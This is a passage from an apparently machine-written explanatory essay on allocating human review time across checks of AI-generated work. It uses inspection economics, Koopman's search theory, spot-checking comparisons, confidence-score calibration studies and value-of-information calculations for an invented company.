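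The other case concerns transactions in a bank or department store. Checking one costs 25 cents and correcting an error later costs $500, so the break-even rate is one in 2,000. At least one transaction in 1,000 contained an error, so under the rule, all of them should be checked. Deming adds that a checker may find only half of the errors. That would raise the break-even rate to one in 1,000, and at the lowest error rate he considers, checking would save only as much as it costs. For critical work, he recommends that two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare their results.

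Checking some of the items is never better than both extremes under these assumptions. If a manufacturer inspects a fraction f of the parts, the average cost per part, leaving out replacements, is

**f × k₁ + (1 − f) × p × k₂**

The cost is a straight line in f, so it is lowest at f = 0 or f = 1, except at the break-even rate, where every fraction costs the same. Deming gives the example of a company that visually inspected 65 of every 1,000 aluminium pieces it bought for making hard disks. He estimated that this plan cost 39 cents a piece, barely less than the 40 cents with no inspection, while full inspection would have cost 20 cents.

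Checking all items or none is optimal if the factory meets two conditions. First, errors are independent and equally likely in every item. Second, the total cost is the sum of the items' costs, each determined in the same way. Checking one item then provides no information about the next and does not change its cost, so if one item is worth checking, all of them are. The result also holds when checkers make mistakes, provided their mistakes are independent.

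A limited budget changes the result only slightly. The invented company checks all of its contract summaries, two thirds of its spreadsheets, and none of its code changes or letters. When checks have a fixed length, reviewers should check only one domain in part, the one where their time runs out.

### What breaks the rule?

The second condition fails when errors do more damage together than separately, or when a company limits its chance of ruin. The best plan checks 67% of the spreadsheets, just enough to meet the earlier 3% monthly cap on the chance of a $900,000 error. A 2.5% cap would require checking 82%, which would move about 2,350 minutes of reviewers' time from contract summaries to spreadsheets. Each minute moved would lose $12 in expected savings, so the stricter cap would cost about $28,000 a month. The company could compare this with the cost of requiring a second signature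 on large payments.

The first condition fails when errors cluster, as when an AI system misreads the same clause in many contracts. Checking a few outputs before deciding about the rest can then work better than checking all or none. Deming uses the term "state of chaos" for deliveries whose quality varies unpredictably above and below the break-even rate. He recommends inspecting everything in these deliveries or following Joyce Orsini's rules. Her rules call for full inspection if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and for none if it costs less than 10 times as much. For ratios in between, the manufacturer tests a sample of 200 and inspects the remainder only if it finds a defect.

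Orsini's rules would be wasteful for a domain with a steady error rate. If 1% of code changes contained an error every month and checks caught half of those errors, a sample of 200 changes would turn up at least one error in about 63% of months. Each time, the company would then check the other 1,800 changes, and those checks would cost twice as much as the losses they prevented.

Even when both conditions hold, the severity may be too uncertain to apply the rule. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls Deming's formula logically sound but says the cost of accepting a defective item is hard to assess because it is mostly damage to the company's reputation. Deming also considers the business lost through dissatisfied customers impossible to estimate. A manager can instead calculate how much an error must cost for a check to be worthwhile. A $20 code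 check with a 0.5% chance of finding an error pays for itself if an error costs more than $4,000. Judging whether a typical code error costs more than that may be easier than estimating its exact cost. Lijo suggests the same approach for judging whether an AI tool saves time, by reporting the error cost at which the answer changes.

Error rates can also change after a company has applied the rule. Deming hoped that better production would eventually make full inspection unnecessary, but Papadakis applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that some needed full inspection indefinitely. A rise in the error rate is more dangerous than a fall, because a company that has stopped checking a domain may not notice it. Deming warns against choosing no inspection out of ignorance, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) advises manufacturers who stop routine inspection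 to keep inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's quality is stable. The invented company should likewise keep checking a sample of code changes and letters to track the error rate, even though correcting the errors doesn't save enough to cover the cost of checking.

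## How long should each check take?

The company's best plan so far gives every contract summary 20 minutes and every spreadsheet 15 until the time runs out, which prevents $160,000 of the expected monthly loss. If reviewers can choose the length of each check, spending longer on a summary or less time on a spreadsheet, the same 20,000 minutes can prevent about $183,000.

### Why do the early minutes find more errors?

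The detection function q(t) gives the chance that a check of t minutes finds an error that is there. A common choice is

**q(t) = 1 − e^(−κt)**

where κ (kappa) measures how quickly checking finds errors. If κ is 0.06, a reviewer has roughly a 6% chance of finding the error in the first minute, and the same chance in any later minute if it is still there to find. Later minutes are worth less because the reviewer has probably found the error already. A second 20 minutes with a contract summary therefore adds only 21 percentage points to the detection chance, the same as a second reviewer's reading.

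The curve describes a random search. If each glance has a small chance g of landing on the target, the chance that n glances all miss is (1 − g)ⁿ, or about e^(−gn). Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, reports that people hunting for a book on randomly ordered shelves roughly follow this curve and scan 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, someone searching 600 books has a 63% chance of finding the right one within four minutes and an 86% chance within eight. Someone searching in perfect order at the same rate would be certain to find it within four minutes, because they would never scan the same shelf twice.

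Huang and colleagues list the same curve among their options for detecting AI errors and give another reason for diminishing returns. Early checking catches the obvious mistakes, while deeper checking requires recalculating figures or consulting an expert. Factories are a closer precedent than bookshelves. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* uses a random-search model to set inspection times that balance the cost of time against the cost of errors. For contract summaries, though, the curve is an assumption the company would have to test.

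### Koopman's search for submarines

The rule for dividing time under this curve comes from the US Navy's hunt for submarines in World War II. Morse led a research group that helped with the hunt, and his colleague Bernard Koopman worked out how to divide a limited search among areas of sea. Koopman's results went into a confidential report, and Koopman (1957) later published the theory openly. According to *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986), searchers used its principles to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968.

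Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, sets out Koopman's simplest case. A submarine is in one of two regions, with probabilities P₁ and P₂ and areas A₁ and A₂. The searchers can sweep a total area E, counting any water they cover twice, and they have to split it into E₁ and E₂. Their chance of finding the submarine is

**P₁ × (1 − e^(−E₁/A₁)) + P₂ × (1 − e^(−E₂/A₂))**

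They should start in the region with the higher probability per square mile, P/A. As they search without success, it becomes less likely that the submarine is there, and they should begin on the other region only when the two are equally promising. If region 1 starts ahead, region 2 gets no effort at all when

**P₂/A₂ ≤ (P₁/A₁) × e^(−E/A₁)**

In one of Morse's examples, a small region covers 20% of the sea and has a 40% chance of containing the target, and the rest has a 60% chance. Under the exponential curve, the searchers should stay in the small region until they have swept an area equal to about 20% of the whole sea, even though the target is more likely to be elsewhere. If they can sweep an area equal to 50% of the sea, they should split the effort almost evenly between the small region and the rest.

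Later work made the method more general. Charnes and Cooper's *The Theory of Search* (1958) recast the problem as convex programming, a standard kind of optimisation. Engler credits this change with making the problem solvable by computer. De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) dropped the exponential curve and derived a condition that the best plan meets for general detection functions. Engler cites oil exploration and mine prospecting as cases where the exponential curve doesn't fit.

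### The equal-marginal-value rule

The company has many errors to find rather than one submarine, but the mathematics is the same. If reviewers spend t minutes on each of a domain's n outputs, the remaining loss is n × p × s × e^(−κt). Another minute spent on one of these outputs prevents

**p × s × κ × e^(−κt)**

Under the exponential curve, a contract reviewer who stops after 20 minutes gives up a minute worth $7.22. A reviewer who reaches the end of a 15-minute spreadsheet check is preventing only $1.22 a minute. Moving a minute from the end of the spreadsheet check to the contract summary therefore gains about $6. Such moves keep paying until the last minute prevents the same loss in every domain that reviewers check. With λ (lambda) for that common value, the best length is

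**t = (1/κ) × ln(p × s × κ / λ)**

If p × s × κ is below λ, even the first moment of a check is worth less than time spent elsewhere, so the domain gets no time. This is Koopman's threshold, with p × s × κ in place of the probability per square mile. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2025) describes the same rule as gradually lowering the minimum rate of return searchers will accept until they use up the budget.

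### How long should the company's checks be?

The company can get κ from the standard checks in the monthly example. A 20-minute check of a contract summary catches 70% of errors, so e^(−20κ) = 0.3 and κ = −ln(0.3) / 20 = 0.0602. The same calculation for the other domains gives:

| Domain | κ | Loss per unchecked output (p × s) | Value per minute at the start (p × s × κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract summaries | 0.0602 | $400 | $24.08 |
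| Spreadsheets | 0.0611 | $50 | $3.05 |
| Letters | 0.7675 | $1 | $0.77 |
| Code changes | 0.0347 | $20 | $0.69 |

The remaining unknown is λ. A lower λ makes every check longer, so the company can try values until the total time matches the budget. Richardson recommends a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values.

| λ | Minutes per contract summary | Minutes per spreadsheet | Total minutes |
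|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 41.3 | 6.9 | 27,600 |
| $3.00 | 34.6 | 0.3 | 17,600 |
| $2.72 | 36.2 | 1.9 | 20,000 |

Checking letters and code changes prevents less than $2.72 in expected losses per minute even at the start, so they get no time. Reviewers spend about 36 minutes on each contract summary and catch 89% of the errors (1 − e^(−0.0602 × 36.2)), which prevents about $177,400 of the $200,000 at stake. They spend about 2 minutes on each spreadsheet and catch 11% of the errors, which prevents about $5,500 of the $50,000 at stake. Together, these checks prevent about $183,000 in expected losses.

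Adjusting the length of each check prevents $23,000 more in losses than the plan with fixed lengths. Longer contract checks prevent about $37,000 more, but they leave less time for checking spreadsheets, which adds about $14,500 in losses there.

The all-or-none rule no longer applies within the spreadsheets, because it holds only for checks of a fixed length. Under the exponential curve, reviewers who spend 2 minutes on each of the 1,000 spreadsheets prevent $5,750 in expected losses. If they spent the same 2,000 minutes checking 133 spreadsheets for 15 minutes each, they would prevent only $4,000.

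The shadow price of another minute, λ, rises from $2 to $2.72, which also strengthens the case for hiring. If reviewer time costs $1 a minute, the company would keep adding it until λ fell to $1, at about 44,700 minutes a month, compared with 25,000 under the plan with fixed lengths. But much of the extra time would extend contract checks past their first half-hour, where the curve is least certain.

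Lijo applies Koopman's theory to AI drafts and finds that if time has a fixed price, the share of outputs that go out with an error is λ / (s × κ), which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. For contract summaries it is $2.72 / ($5,000 × 0.0602), or 0.9%. A better AI system lets reviewers finish sooner, but they let through as many errors as before, until the system is so good that they should stop checking. With a fixed budget, reviewers can use the time they save elsewhere, which lowers λ and therefore the share of outputs that go out with an error. If the error rate in contract summaries halved to 4%, the best check would shrink from 36 minutes to 29, and the errors that slip through would fall only from about 4.5 a month to 3.6.

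### When does the curve fail?

Two minutes per spreadsheet should make a manager suspicious, because a reviewer may need longer than that to open the source data and can't find an error before then. If opening the data takes five minutes and a 15-minute check still catches 60% of errors, the two-minute checks would catch nothing, and the company's plan would prevent $177,000 rather than $183,000.

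With a set-up time, a reviewer should either skip a spreadsheet or check it for long enough to make the set-up worthwhile. The most efficient spreadsheet check takes about 14 minutes and prevents $2.01 in losses a minute. Contract summaries are still worth $2.17 a minute after 40 minutes of reading, so the company should spend its whole budget on them, at 40 minutes each, and skip the spreadsheets. That prevents $182,000 in losses, almost as much as originally calculated. Because the value of a minute spent on a spreadsheet rises before it falls, comparing the value of the last minute isn't enough. Morse likewise warns that search effort is hard to optimise when returns don't diminish steadily.

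The curve also implies that a reviewer who reads for long enough will find every error. No amount of reading will reveal that a contract summary ignores a side letter the reviewer has never seen. A detection function with a ceiling c allows for such errors:

**q(t) = c × (1 − e^(−κt))**

Suppose reviewers can't find 20% of contract errors however long they read, so c is 0.8. To catch 70% of all contract errors in 20 minutes, they must find the remaining 80% faster, which raises κ to 0.104. The best plan then gives about 27 minutes to each contract summary and between 6 and 7 minutes to each spreadsheet, and prevents $167,000 in losses. If the company kept to 36 minutes per summary and 2 per spreadsheet, it would prevent $162,000.

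A measured detection chance of 70% at 20 minutes fits both curves, but at 40 minutes the original curve gives 91% and the one with a ceiling gives 79%. A company that plants errors to measure q should therefore have reviewers read some of the altered summaries for 20 minutes and others for 40.

Errors that are merely hard to find have a similar but weaker effect. Richardson mentions work on searches in which κ is uncertain. If some contract errors have a high κ and others a low one, reviewers find the easy ones first, and a longer check gains less than you would expect from a single average κ.

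If a reviewer works down a list and compares each figure with its source once, they find as many errors in the tenth minute as in the first, and further checking has no value once they reach the end of the list. The fixed-length plan is then the right one. The company could find out whether its checks follow this pattern by recording when in each check its reviewers find errors.

### How much do the estimates matter?

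The best length of a spreadsheet check is sensitive to the estimates, because checking a spreadsheet is worth $3.05 a minute at first, only just above λ. If the severity of a spreadsheet error is $550 rather than $1,000, reviewers should skip the spreadsheets. If it is $1,900, they should spend more than 5 minutes on each. The company's loss from keeping to the original plan is less sensitive, because minutes near the margin are worth about the same wherever reviewers spend them. It would lose about $1,700 a month if the severity is $550 and $4,200 if it is $1,900.

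Larger mistakes in estimating the error rate waste more time, and underestimating it wastes more than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value checks too little and loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed defects. One who believes it is ten times its true value checks too much and loses about 7 minutes. Both figures assume that the reviewer still does some checking. When the company is unsure of an error rate, it should therefore lean towards longer checks if it can add reviewer time. If reviewer time is fixed, the extra minutes have to come from another domain.

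Koopman's plan is optimal only according to the searchers' own estimates of where the target is. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) gives an example with two equal regions, in which the target is in region 1 and the searchers put the chance of that at two thirds. The plan that is optimal by their estimate misses the target about 1.4 times as often as a plan that favours region 1 more heavily, but they could not have known to choose the other plan without knowing where the target was. The company is in a better position than someone searching for a single lost submarine, because its AI system makes errors every month and the company can use them to replace a guess about p with a measured rate.

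The company shouldn't expect reviewers to find the best length for each check by instinct. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* tested ten people on an inspection task that combined searching with deciding. The participants adjusted their decisions to the probabilities and costs, as the optimal model predicts, but often fell back on simpler rules. A manager who wants reviewers to spend 36 minutes on each contract summary will probably have to set that time explicitly.

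## How much does checking every domain at the same rate waste?

Setting a separate length for each kind of check requires estimates that many companies don't have. The simplest alternative is uniform spot-checking, in which reviewers check a random sample of outputs from every domain, using the same sampling rate throughout. With checks of standard length, the invented company can check 25% of the outputs in each domain in its 20,000 minutes.

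| Domain | Outputs checked | Minutes | Loss prevented | Loss prevented by the ranked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1,250 | 3,750 | $1,125 | $0 |
| Spreadsheets | 250 | 3,750 | $7,500 | $20,000 |
| Contract summaries | 125 | 2,500 | $35,000 | $140,000 |
| Code changes | 500 | 10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Total | | 20,000 | $48,625 | $160,000 |

The uniform plan prevents $48,625 a month in error costs, $111,375 less than ranking the domains by value per minute. Code changes and letters take up 69% of the review time and account for 13% of the benefit. Reviewers could prevent the same $48,625 by reading 174 contract summaries, which would take 58 hours instead of 333.

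### Why does the programme look worthwhile?

The uniform plan prevents an average of $2.43 in losses per minute of checking. If a reviewer costs $1 a minute, the plan's net gain is $28,625. But the 13,750 minutes spent on code and letters cost $13,750 and prevent only $6,125 in losses. If the company cut those minutes instead of moving them to other domains, its net gain would rise to $36,250.

Relying on the average also leads the company to hire too many reviewers. Under a uniform plan, extra time always goes to the same mix of work, so every additional minute appears to be worth $2.43. If reviewer time costs $1 a minute, the company would keep hiring until it checked everything, for a net gain of $114,500. Under the ranked plan, it would stop at 25,000 minutes, after checking the contract summaries and spreadsheets, and gain $145,000 with less than a third of the reviewer time.

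A manager who records results by domain can find most of the waste without a full ranking. Moving 7,500 minutes of checking from code to contract summaries would cover every summary and prevent another $101,250 in losses, which is 91% of the gain from switching to the ranked plan.

### How does the waste depend on the differences between domains?

Let T be the time it would take to check everything, f the fraction of a domain that reviewers check and v the domain's value per minute. Averaging over all the minutes in T, so that domains with more checking to do count for more, any plan prevents T × average(f × v). A uniform plan with the same budget uses the average f everywhere and prevents T × average(f) × average(v). The difference is

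**extra loss prevented = T × (average(f × v) − average(f) × average(v))**

The part in brackets is the covariance between f and v, which is large when reviewers check the most where a minute of checking is worth the most. For the ranked plan, the formula gives 80,000 × (2.00 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about $111,400.

If a minute of checking were worth $2.43 in every domain, the covariance would be zero and all plans that used the full budget would do equally well. If each domain's value moved halfway towards the average, the ranking would stay the same and the waste would halve. A company therefore loses little by checking every domain at the same rate if a minute of checking is worth nearly the same in each.

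The waste also depends on the budget, because both plans check the same outputs once there is time to check them all:

| Minutes available | Uniform plan prevents | Ranked plan prevents | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $24,300 | $140,000 | $115,700 |
| 20,000 | $48,600 | $160,000 | $111,400 |
| 40,000 | $97,300 | $177,500 | $80,300 |
| 80,000 | $194,500 | $194,500 | $0 |

These amounts come from invented figures, but government inspectors have faced a similar choice. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which an environmental regulator in India doubled its inspections of some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random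 ones.

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, also assigned some of its inspections at random. On average, each prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would avert the most injuries. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, even though that ranking ignores how much an inspection would help. Inspections mainly work by changing what employers do afterwards, while the company's checks correct individual errors, so the company's gain from better targeting may differ in size.

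### What if the number of checks stays fixed?

A company can fix the number of checks instead of the share. Suppose it always checks 125 contract summaries a month. If the AI's output rises from 500 to 1,000 summaries, those checks still prevent $35,000 in losses, but the remaining loss rises from $165,000 to $365,000.

The same thing happens within a single document. A reviewer who always checks five clauses learns less about a long contract summary than about a short one. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model this with a document that contains n claims. A reliable document has no false claims and an unreliable one has k. A reviewer checks b claims at random and passes the document if all of them are correct. An unreliable document passes only if the reviewer happens to miss every false claim. With 10 claims, 2 of them false, and 5 checks, the probability of that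 is

**8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 22%**

Bańka and Chudziak then ask how likely a document is to be reliable once it has passed, which they call the predictive value of a pass. If r is the share of documents that are reliable and m the chance that an unreliable one passes, Bayes' rule gives

**predictive value of a pass = r / (r + (1 − r) × m)**

If half of all documents are reliable, the 10-claim document has a predictive value of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22), or 82%. In the next table, every unreliable document still contains two false claims, but the number of correct claims increases.

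| Claims in the document | Unreliable documents that pass 5 checks | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

After five checks of the longer document, a pass is almost no evidence of reliability, since half of all documents were reliable to begin with. But the overall pass rate rises from 61% to 94%, which a manager could mistake for better quality.

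For large documents, m is close to e^(−b × k / n), the same exponential curve as in random search. It depends on the share of claims checked, b/n, so the number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of claims. The right target depends on the stakes. If using an unreliable document does four times as much harm as using a reliable one does good, a pass justifies using the document only when the pass has a predictive value of at least 80%. Five checks are enough for a document with 10 claims, but with 20 claims they give a predictive value of only 64%.

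Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on documents assembled from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by text and tables. For each setting, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents and ran 20 simulated audits on each document. The results closely matched the formula, as did those from a repeat with FEVER, a similar collection based on text alone. When 5 of a document's 80 claims were false, raising the number of checks from 3 to 10 cut the share of unreliable documents that passed from 82% to 50%.

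The simulated reviewer knew every claim's label and never made a mistake, so these tests confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about how people check AI-written documents. The claims were also equally important, and errors did not cluster.

The effect is much weaker when longer documents contain proportionally more errors. With 20% of the claims false in every unreliable document, the predictive value fell only from 82% at 10 claims to 76% at 80. But this comparison assumes that half of the documents are reliable at any length, even though a longer document has more chances to contain an error. At the earlier example's 3% error rate per clause, if five clauses have been checked and are correct, the chance that all the others are correct is 86% (0.97⁵) in a 10-clause summary and 10% (0.97⁷⁵) in an 80-clause one. Under either assumption, a fixed number of checks is a poor basis for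 approving long documents.

### Could the AI's confidence scores replace domains?

Many AI systems can give a confidence score for an output, and a second model can score it too. If those scores were accurate enough, the company could ignore domains and check the outputs with the lowest scores.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this can work. Its simplest method is close to the two-threshold rule of Kiyani and colleagues, but people check everything below a single threshold and a small random share of what lies above it. The user chooses the largest share of errors that may escape, say 10%, and the method moves the threshold to meet that target. When a random check above the threshold finds an error, the threshold rises a lot, because there are probably many similar errors that nobody saw. When a check below the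 threshold finds one, the threshold falls slightly. With random checks of 5%, the rise is 170 times as large as the fall.

In the long run, the method meets its target even if the scores are useless, provided errors keep occurring; poor scores just mean people have to check more. Purely random checks must cover 90% of all decisions to miss no more than 10% of the errors. In tests on screening unsafe chatbot answers, coding interview transcripts and labelling data, the methods mostly stayed close to their targets and needed fewer checks than random selection.

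But Gibbs and colleagues assume that every check costs the same and always finds the error, and their target counts all errors equally. A confidence score can at best replace the error rate when calculating the value of checking per minute. The other terms still depend on the domain. Checking a letter with a 40% chance of an error is worth $6 a minute and checking a contract summary with a 5% chance is worth $8.75, but a single confidence threshold would send the letter to a reviewer first.

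The scores would also have to mean the same thing in every domain. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. When estimating how long a person would live, they assigned a 34% chance to being within one year of the answer but were right about 10% of the time. They assigned an 81% chance to being within 20 years and were right 92% of the time. Under a single confidence threshold, reviewers would therefore check too little of the hard work and too much of the easy work.

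Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on questions with images and found that all were overconfident. Even Claude Sonnet 5, which was among the better calibrated, overstated its accuracy by 10 percentage points. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, found that newer models are not always better calibrated.

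A company can correct overconfidence by comparing confidence scores with the results of checks in each domain. If 12% of contract summaries with a score of 0.95 contain an error, it can treat 0.95 as 0.88. No correction helps if right and wrong outputs get the same scores. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) measured how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. Across 33 models, the average was 75% for applied and professional questions but only about 66% for natural science and formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89% on the applied questions and 49% on the science ones, so its confidence did not help find its scientific errors. Most individual models' profiles changed a lot when Cacioli split the questions in half, so a company would have to measure how well confidence separates right from wrong outputs on its own work.

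### Do separate thresholds work better?

If a score means different things in different groups, the obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each group. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, tested this on 500 short programming problems (MBPP) and 5,000 maths problems (MATH). Each answer got an uncertainty score based on the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. Yang divided the score by the expected cost of a check, estimated from the length of the problem, and compared two policies:

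- **Shared threshold:** check the answers with the highest ratio of uncertainty to cost, wherever they come from.
- **Separate thresholds:** sort the answers into four groups by expected cost, and check the highest ratios in each group, aiming for the same share of every group.

The outcome was the hit rate, the share of checked answers that contained an error. With a budget of 10% of the cost of checking everything, the results were:

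| Problems and model | Random checks | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, LLaMA3-8B | 63.0% | 71.2% | 88.2% | +17.0 points |
| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 51.3% | 51.1% | 59.2% | +8.1 points |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 63.6% | 67.1% | +3.4 points |
| Maths, LLaMA3-8B | 60.5% | 84.8% | 79.9% | −4.9 points |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 24.2% | 52.4% | 32.2% | −20.2 points |

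Separate thresholds helped on all the programming tests, although the gain for Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. They hurt on maths, where they lost most of the advantage over random checks for Qwen3-8B. The differences shrank with larger budgets, and with a 50% budget, separate thresholds were slightly better in all five settings.

A shared threshold can check error-prone answers less often than more reliable ones, as it did with Qwen3-8B's answers to programming problems. Of the answers to problems that took the most effort to check, 71% contained an error, compared with 42% for those that took the least. But the score barely separated right answers from wrong ones in the high-effort group, and dividing by the effort required pushed those answers further down the list. With a 20% budget, the shared threshold checked 15% of the high-effort group and 31% of the low-effort group. Separate thresholds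 checked 19% of each and found more errors in the high-effort group.

Dividing the answers into groups helped only when the groups captured a real difference. In a control with the same model and budget, the hit rate was 60.4% with a shared threshold, 64.4% with groups based on cost and 59.0% with random groups. Yang attributes the losses on maths to groups that didn't match differences in the quality of the score. Another possible reason is that Yang's separate thresholds aim to check every group at the same rate, which gives up any advantage from checking some groups more than others. Uniform spot-checking has the same flaw, although Yang's method chooses answers within each group better than random selection does.

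Yang also proposes a test for deciding whether to use a separate threshold for each group. The company compares separate thresholds with a shared one on a set of answers with known results. It uses separate thresholds only if they do no worse, and if both the error rate and the quality of the score vary enough between groups. In a reanalysis with a 10% budget, this rule kept the shared threshold for Qwen3-8B on maths, where the hit rate was 52.5%, compared with 33.0% for separate thresholds. For LLaMA3-8B on programming, it used separate thresholds often enough to keep most of their gain.

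All three models were small and are now far behind the best ones, so the sizes of these gains and losses are weak evidence about current systems. The groups were bands of expected cost within one kind of task, which is a weaker division than one between domains such as letters and contracts. The hit rate also counts every error equally, so a policy could score well by finding many low-cost errors.

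The invented company would do best to use domains and scores together. It gets the severity of an error, the chance of detecting one and the length of a check from the domain, along with the data for turning a score into a chance of error. Reviewers can then rank individual outputs by the value of checking them per minute. Suppose a score flags 200 of the 1,000 spreadsheets, and 15% of those contain an error, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Checking a flagged spreadsheet is worth $6 a minute, and checking an unflagged one is worth $1. After reading all the contract summaries, reviewers would start with the flagged spreadsheets. They would prevent $165,000 in losses in total, $5,000 more than without the score. That gain is much smaller than the $111,375 from ranking the domains.

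### When are uniform rates reasonable?

A company that knows nothing about its error rates or severities has no basis for ranking its domains. Checking every domain at a 25% rate prevents, on average, a quarter of the loss that full checking would prevent, whatever the true figures are. A ranking based on bad guesses can do much worse. For example, putting code changes first would use up the invented company's whole budget and prevent about a fifth as much loss as uniform checking.

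Complete ignorance is rare, though, and a rough ranking can be good enough. If the company wrongly put spreadsheets ahead of contract summaries, it would still prevent $100,000 in losses, twice as much as the uniform plan. The Indian regulator targeted its inspections successfully even though, as Duflo and colleagues found, its information about pollution was poor.

Uniform rates also make sense when domains are so similar that the gain from ranking them wouldn't justify the effort of making the estimates. A single rate is easy to explain, doesn't require anyone to defend the choice of domains, and doesn't need revising after every model update. It also suits a company that wants to measure its overall error rate. Choi and colleagues found that sampling every group at the same rate is nearly as precise as the best possible allocation.

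The strongest reason to check low-value domains is that people may take less care without checks. If staff know that nobody reads code changes, they may stop testing the AI's code before they submit it, and an outside supplier may do the same. If this raised the error rate in code from 1% to 4%, the company would lose another $120,000 a month, more than the ranked plan gains over the uniform one.

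Polluters respond to predictable checks. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied US areas where official air quality measurements were scheduled once every six days. Satellite data showed significantly dirtier air on the days without measurements, because polluters cut emissions briefly while the monitors were running.

Deterrence requires checks that people can't predict, but it doesn't require checking everything at the same rate. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, a US standard for company audits, auditors concentrate on the largest risks but also vary their procedures unpredictably from year to year. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a similar mix for testing whether researchers at AI companies understand the work their AI systems do. Auditors would choose some projects because of warning signs and others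 at random, and would prepare each audit without telling the researchers.

The invented company could do the same by checking a random 2% of its letters and code changes. These checks would take 1,100 minutes away from spreadsheets and prevent $490 in losses, whereas the same time spent on spreadsheets would have prevented $2,200. The net cost of about $1,700 a month is small compared with the $111,375 that a uniform rate wastes.

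The penalty determines whether a 2% rate is enough to deter carelessness. Suppose a supplier saves $5 by not testing a code change, and a check has a 50% chance of revealing that the test was skipped. At a 2% rate, the penalty must exceed $500 to make skipping the test unprofitable. At 25%, it only has to exceed $40. A company that can't impose large penalties may therefore need to check suppliers' code at a higher rate, but it can limit that rate to their code.

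## When is a check worth making for what it teaches?

Checking a random 2% of code changes can deter carelessness, and it also shows how often the AI errs in code. So far the company has valued a check only by the loss it prevents. By that measure, a code check isn't worth making. At $1 a minute it costs $20, but it prevents an average loss of only $10, since the estimated error rate is 1% and the break-even rate is 2%. But that estimate could be wrong. If the true rate were 5% and the company had stopped checking code, it would lose a lot of money every month without noticing.

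A check corrects one output and provides evidence about all the others in its domain. That evidence can justify checks that cost more than the errors they correct.

### When does information have value?

The value of information is the expected gain from better decisions that a piece of evidence makes possible. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from learning the truth before deciding:

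**value of perfect information = average payoff if you learn the truth first − payoff of the best choice you can make now**

The expected value of sample information is the same calculation with a sample result in place of the truth. Because a sample can be misleading, it is never worth more than perfect information. A manager can therefore reject any study that costs more than perfect information is worth.

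Information is worth nothing if no possible result would change the decision. Contract summaries, for example, come first in the ranking whether their error rate is 4% or 15%, and the company reads all of them anyway, so a more precise estimate wouldn't prevent any loss. A more precise estimate for letters wouldn't prevent any loss either if the company is sure that their error rate is between 1% and 4%, because checking them breaks even at 6.7%.

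*When Should Humans Step In?* applies this idea within a single piece of work. In its simpler, linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect of a scientific paper depends on how much that aspect affects the final score and how uncertain it remains after an AI has judged it. In a test on about 3,400 conference papers, 20% to 30% of the human judgments predicted the final scores about as well as a full human review.

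### What would it be worth to know the error rate in code?

Suppose the managers think there is a 90% chance that the error rate in code is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 5.5%. The average is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, as in the monthly example. An error that reaches use still costs $2,000, and a check still catches half the errors (q = 0.5).

| Error rate | Loss one check prevents (p × q × s) | Net gain per check | Net gain from checking all 2,000 changes |
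|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 | −$15 | −$30,000 |
| 5.5% | $55 | $35 | $70,000 |
| 1% (the average) | $10 | −$10 | −$20,000 |

With no further information, the company should check nothing, for a net gain of zero. If it could learn the true rate first, it would still check nothing with 90% probability, but with 10% probability it would check everything and gain $70,000 a month. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $70,000 = $7,000 a month.

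### What is a sample of 50 worth?

The company can't learn the exact rate, but it can check 50 code changes at random. The checks cost 50 × $20 = $1,000 and prevent 50 × $10 = $500 in expected losses, so the net cost is $500. Whether the $500 is worth spending depends on what the company does with the result.

The chance that a check finds an error (p × q) is 0.5% × 0.5 = 0.25% at the low rate and 5.5% × 0.5 = 2.75% at the high rate. The chances for the whole sample follow:

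- **No errors found:** 0.9975⁵⁰ = 88.2% at the low rate, and 0.9725⁵⁰ = 24.8% at the high rate.
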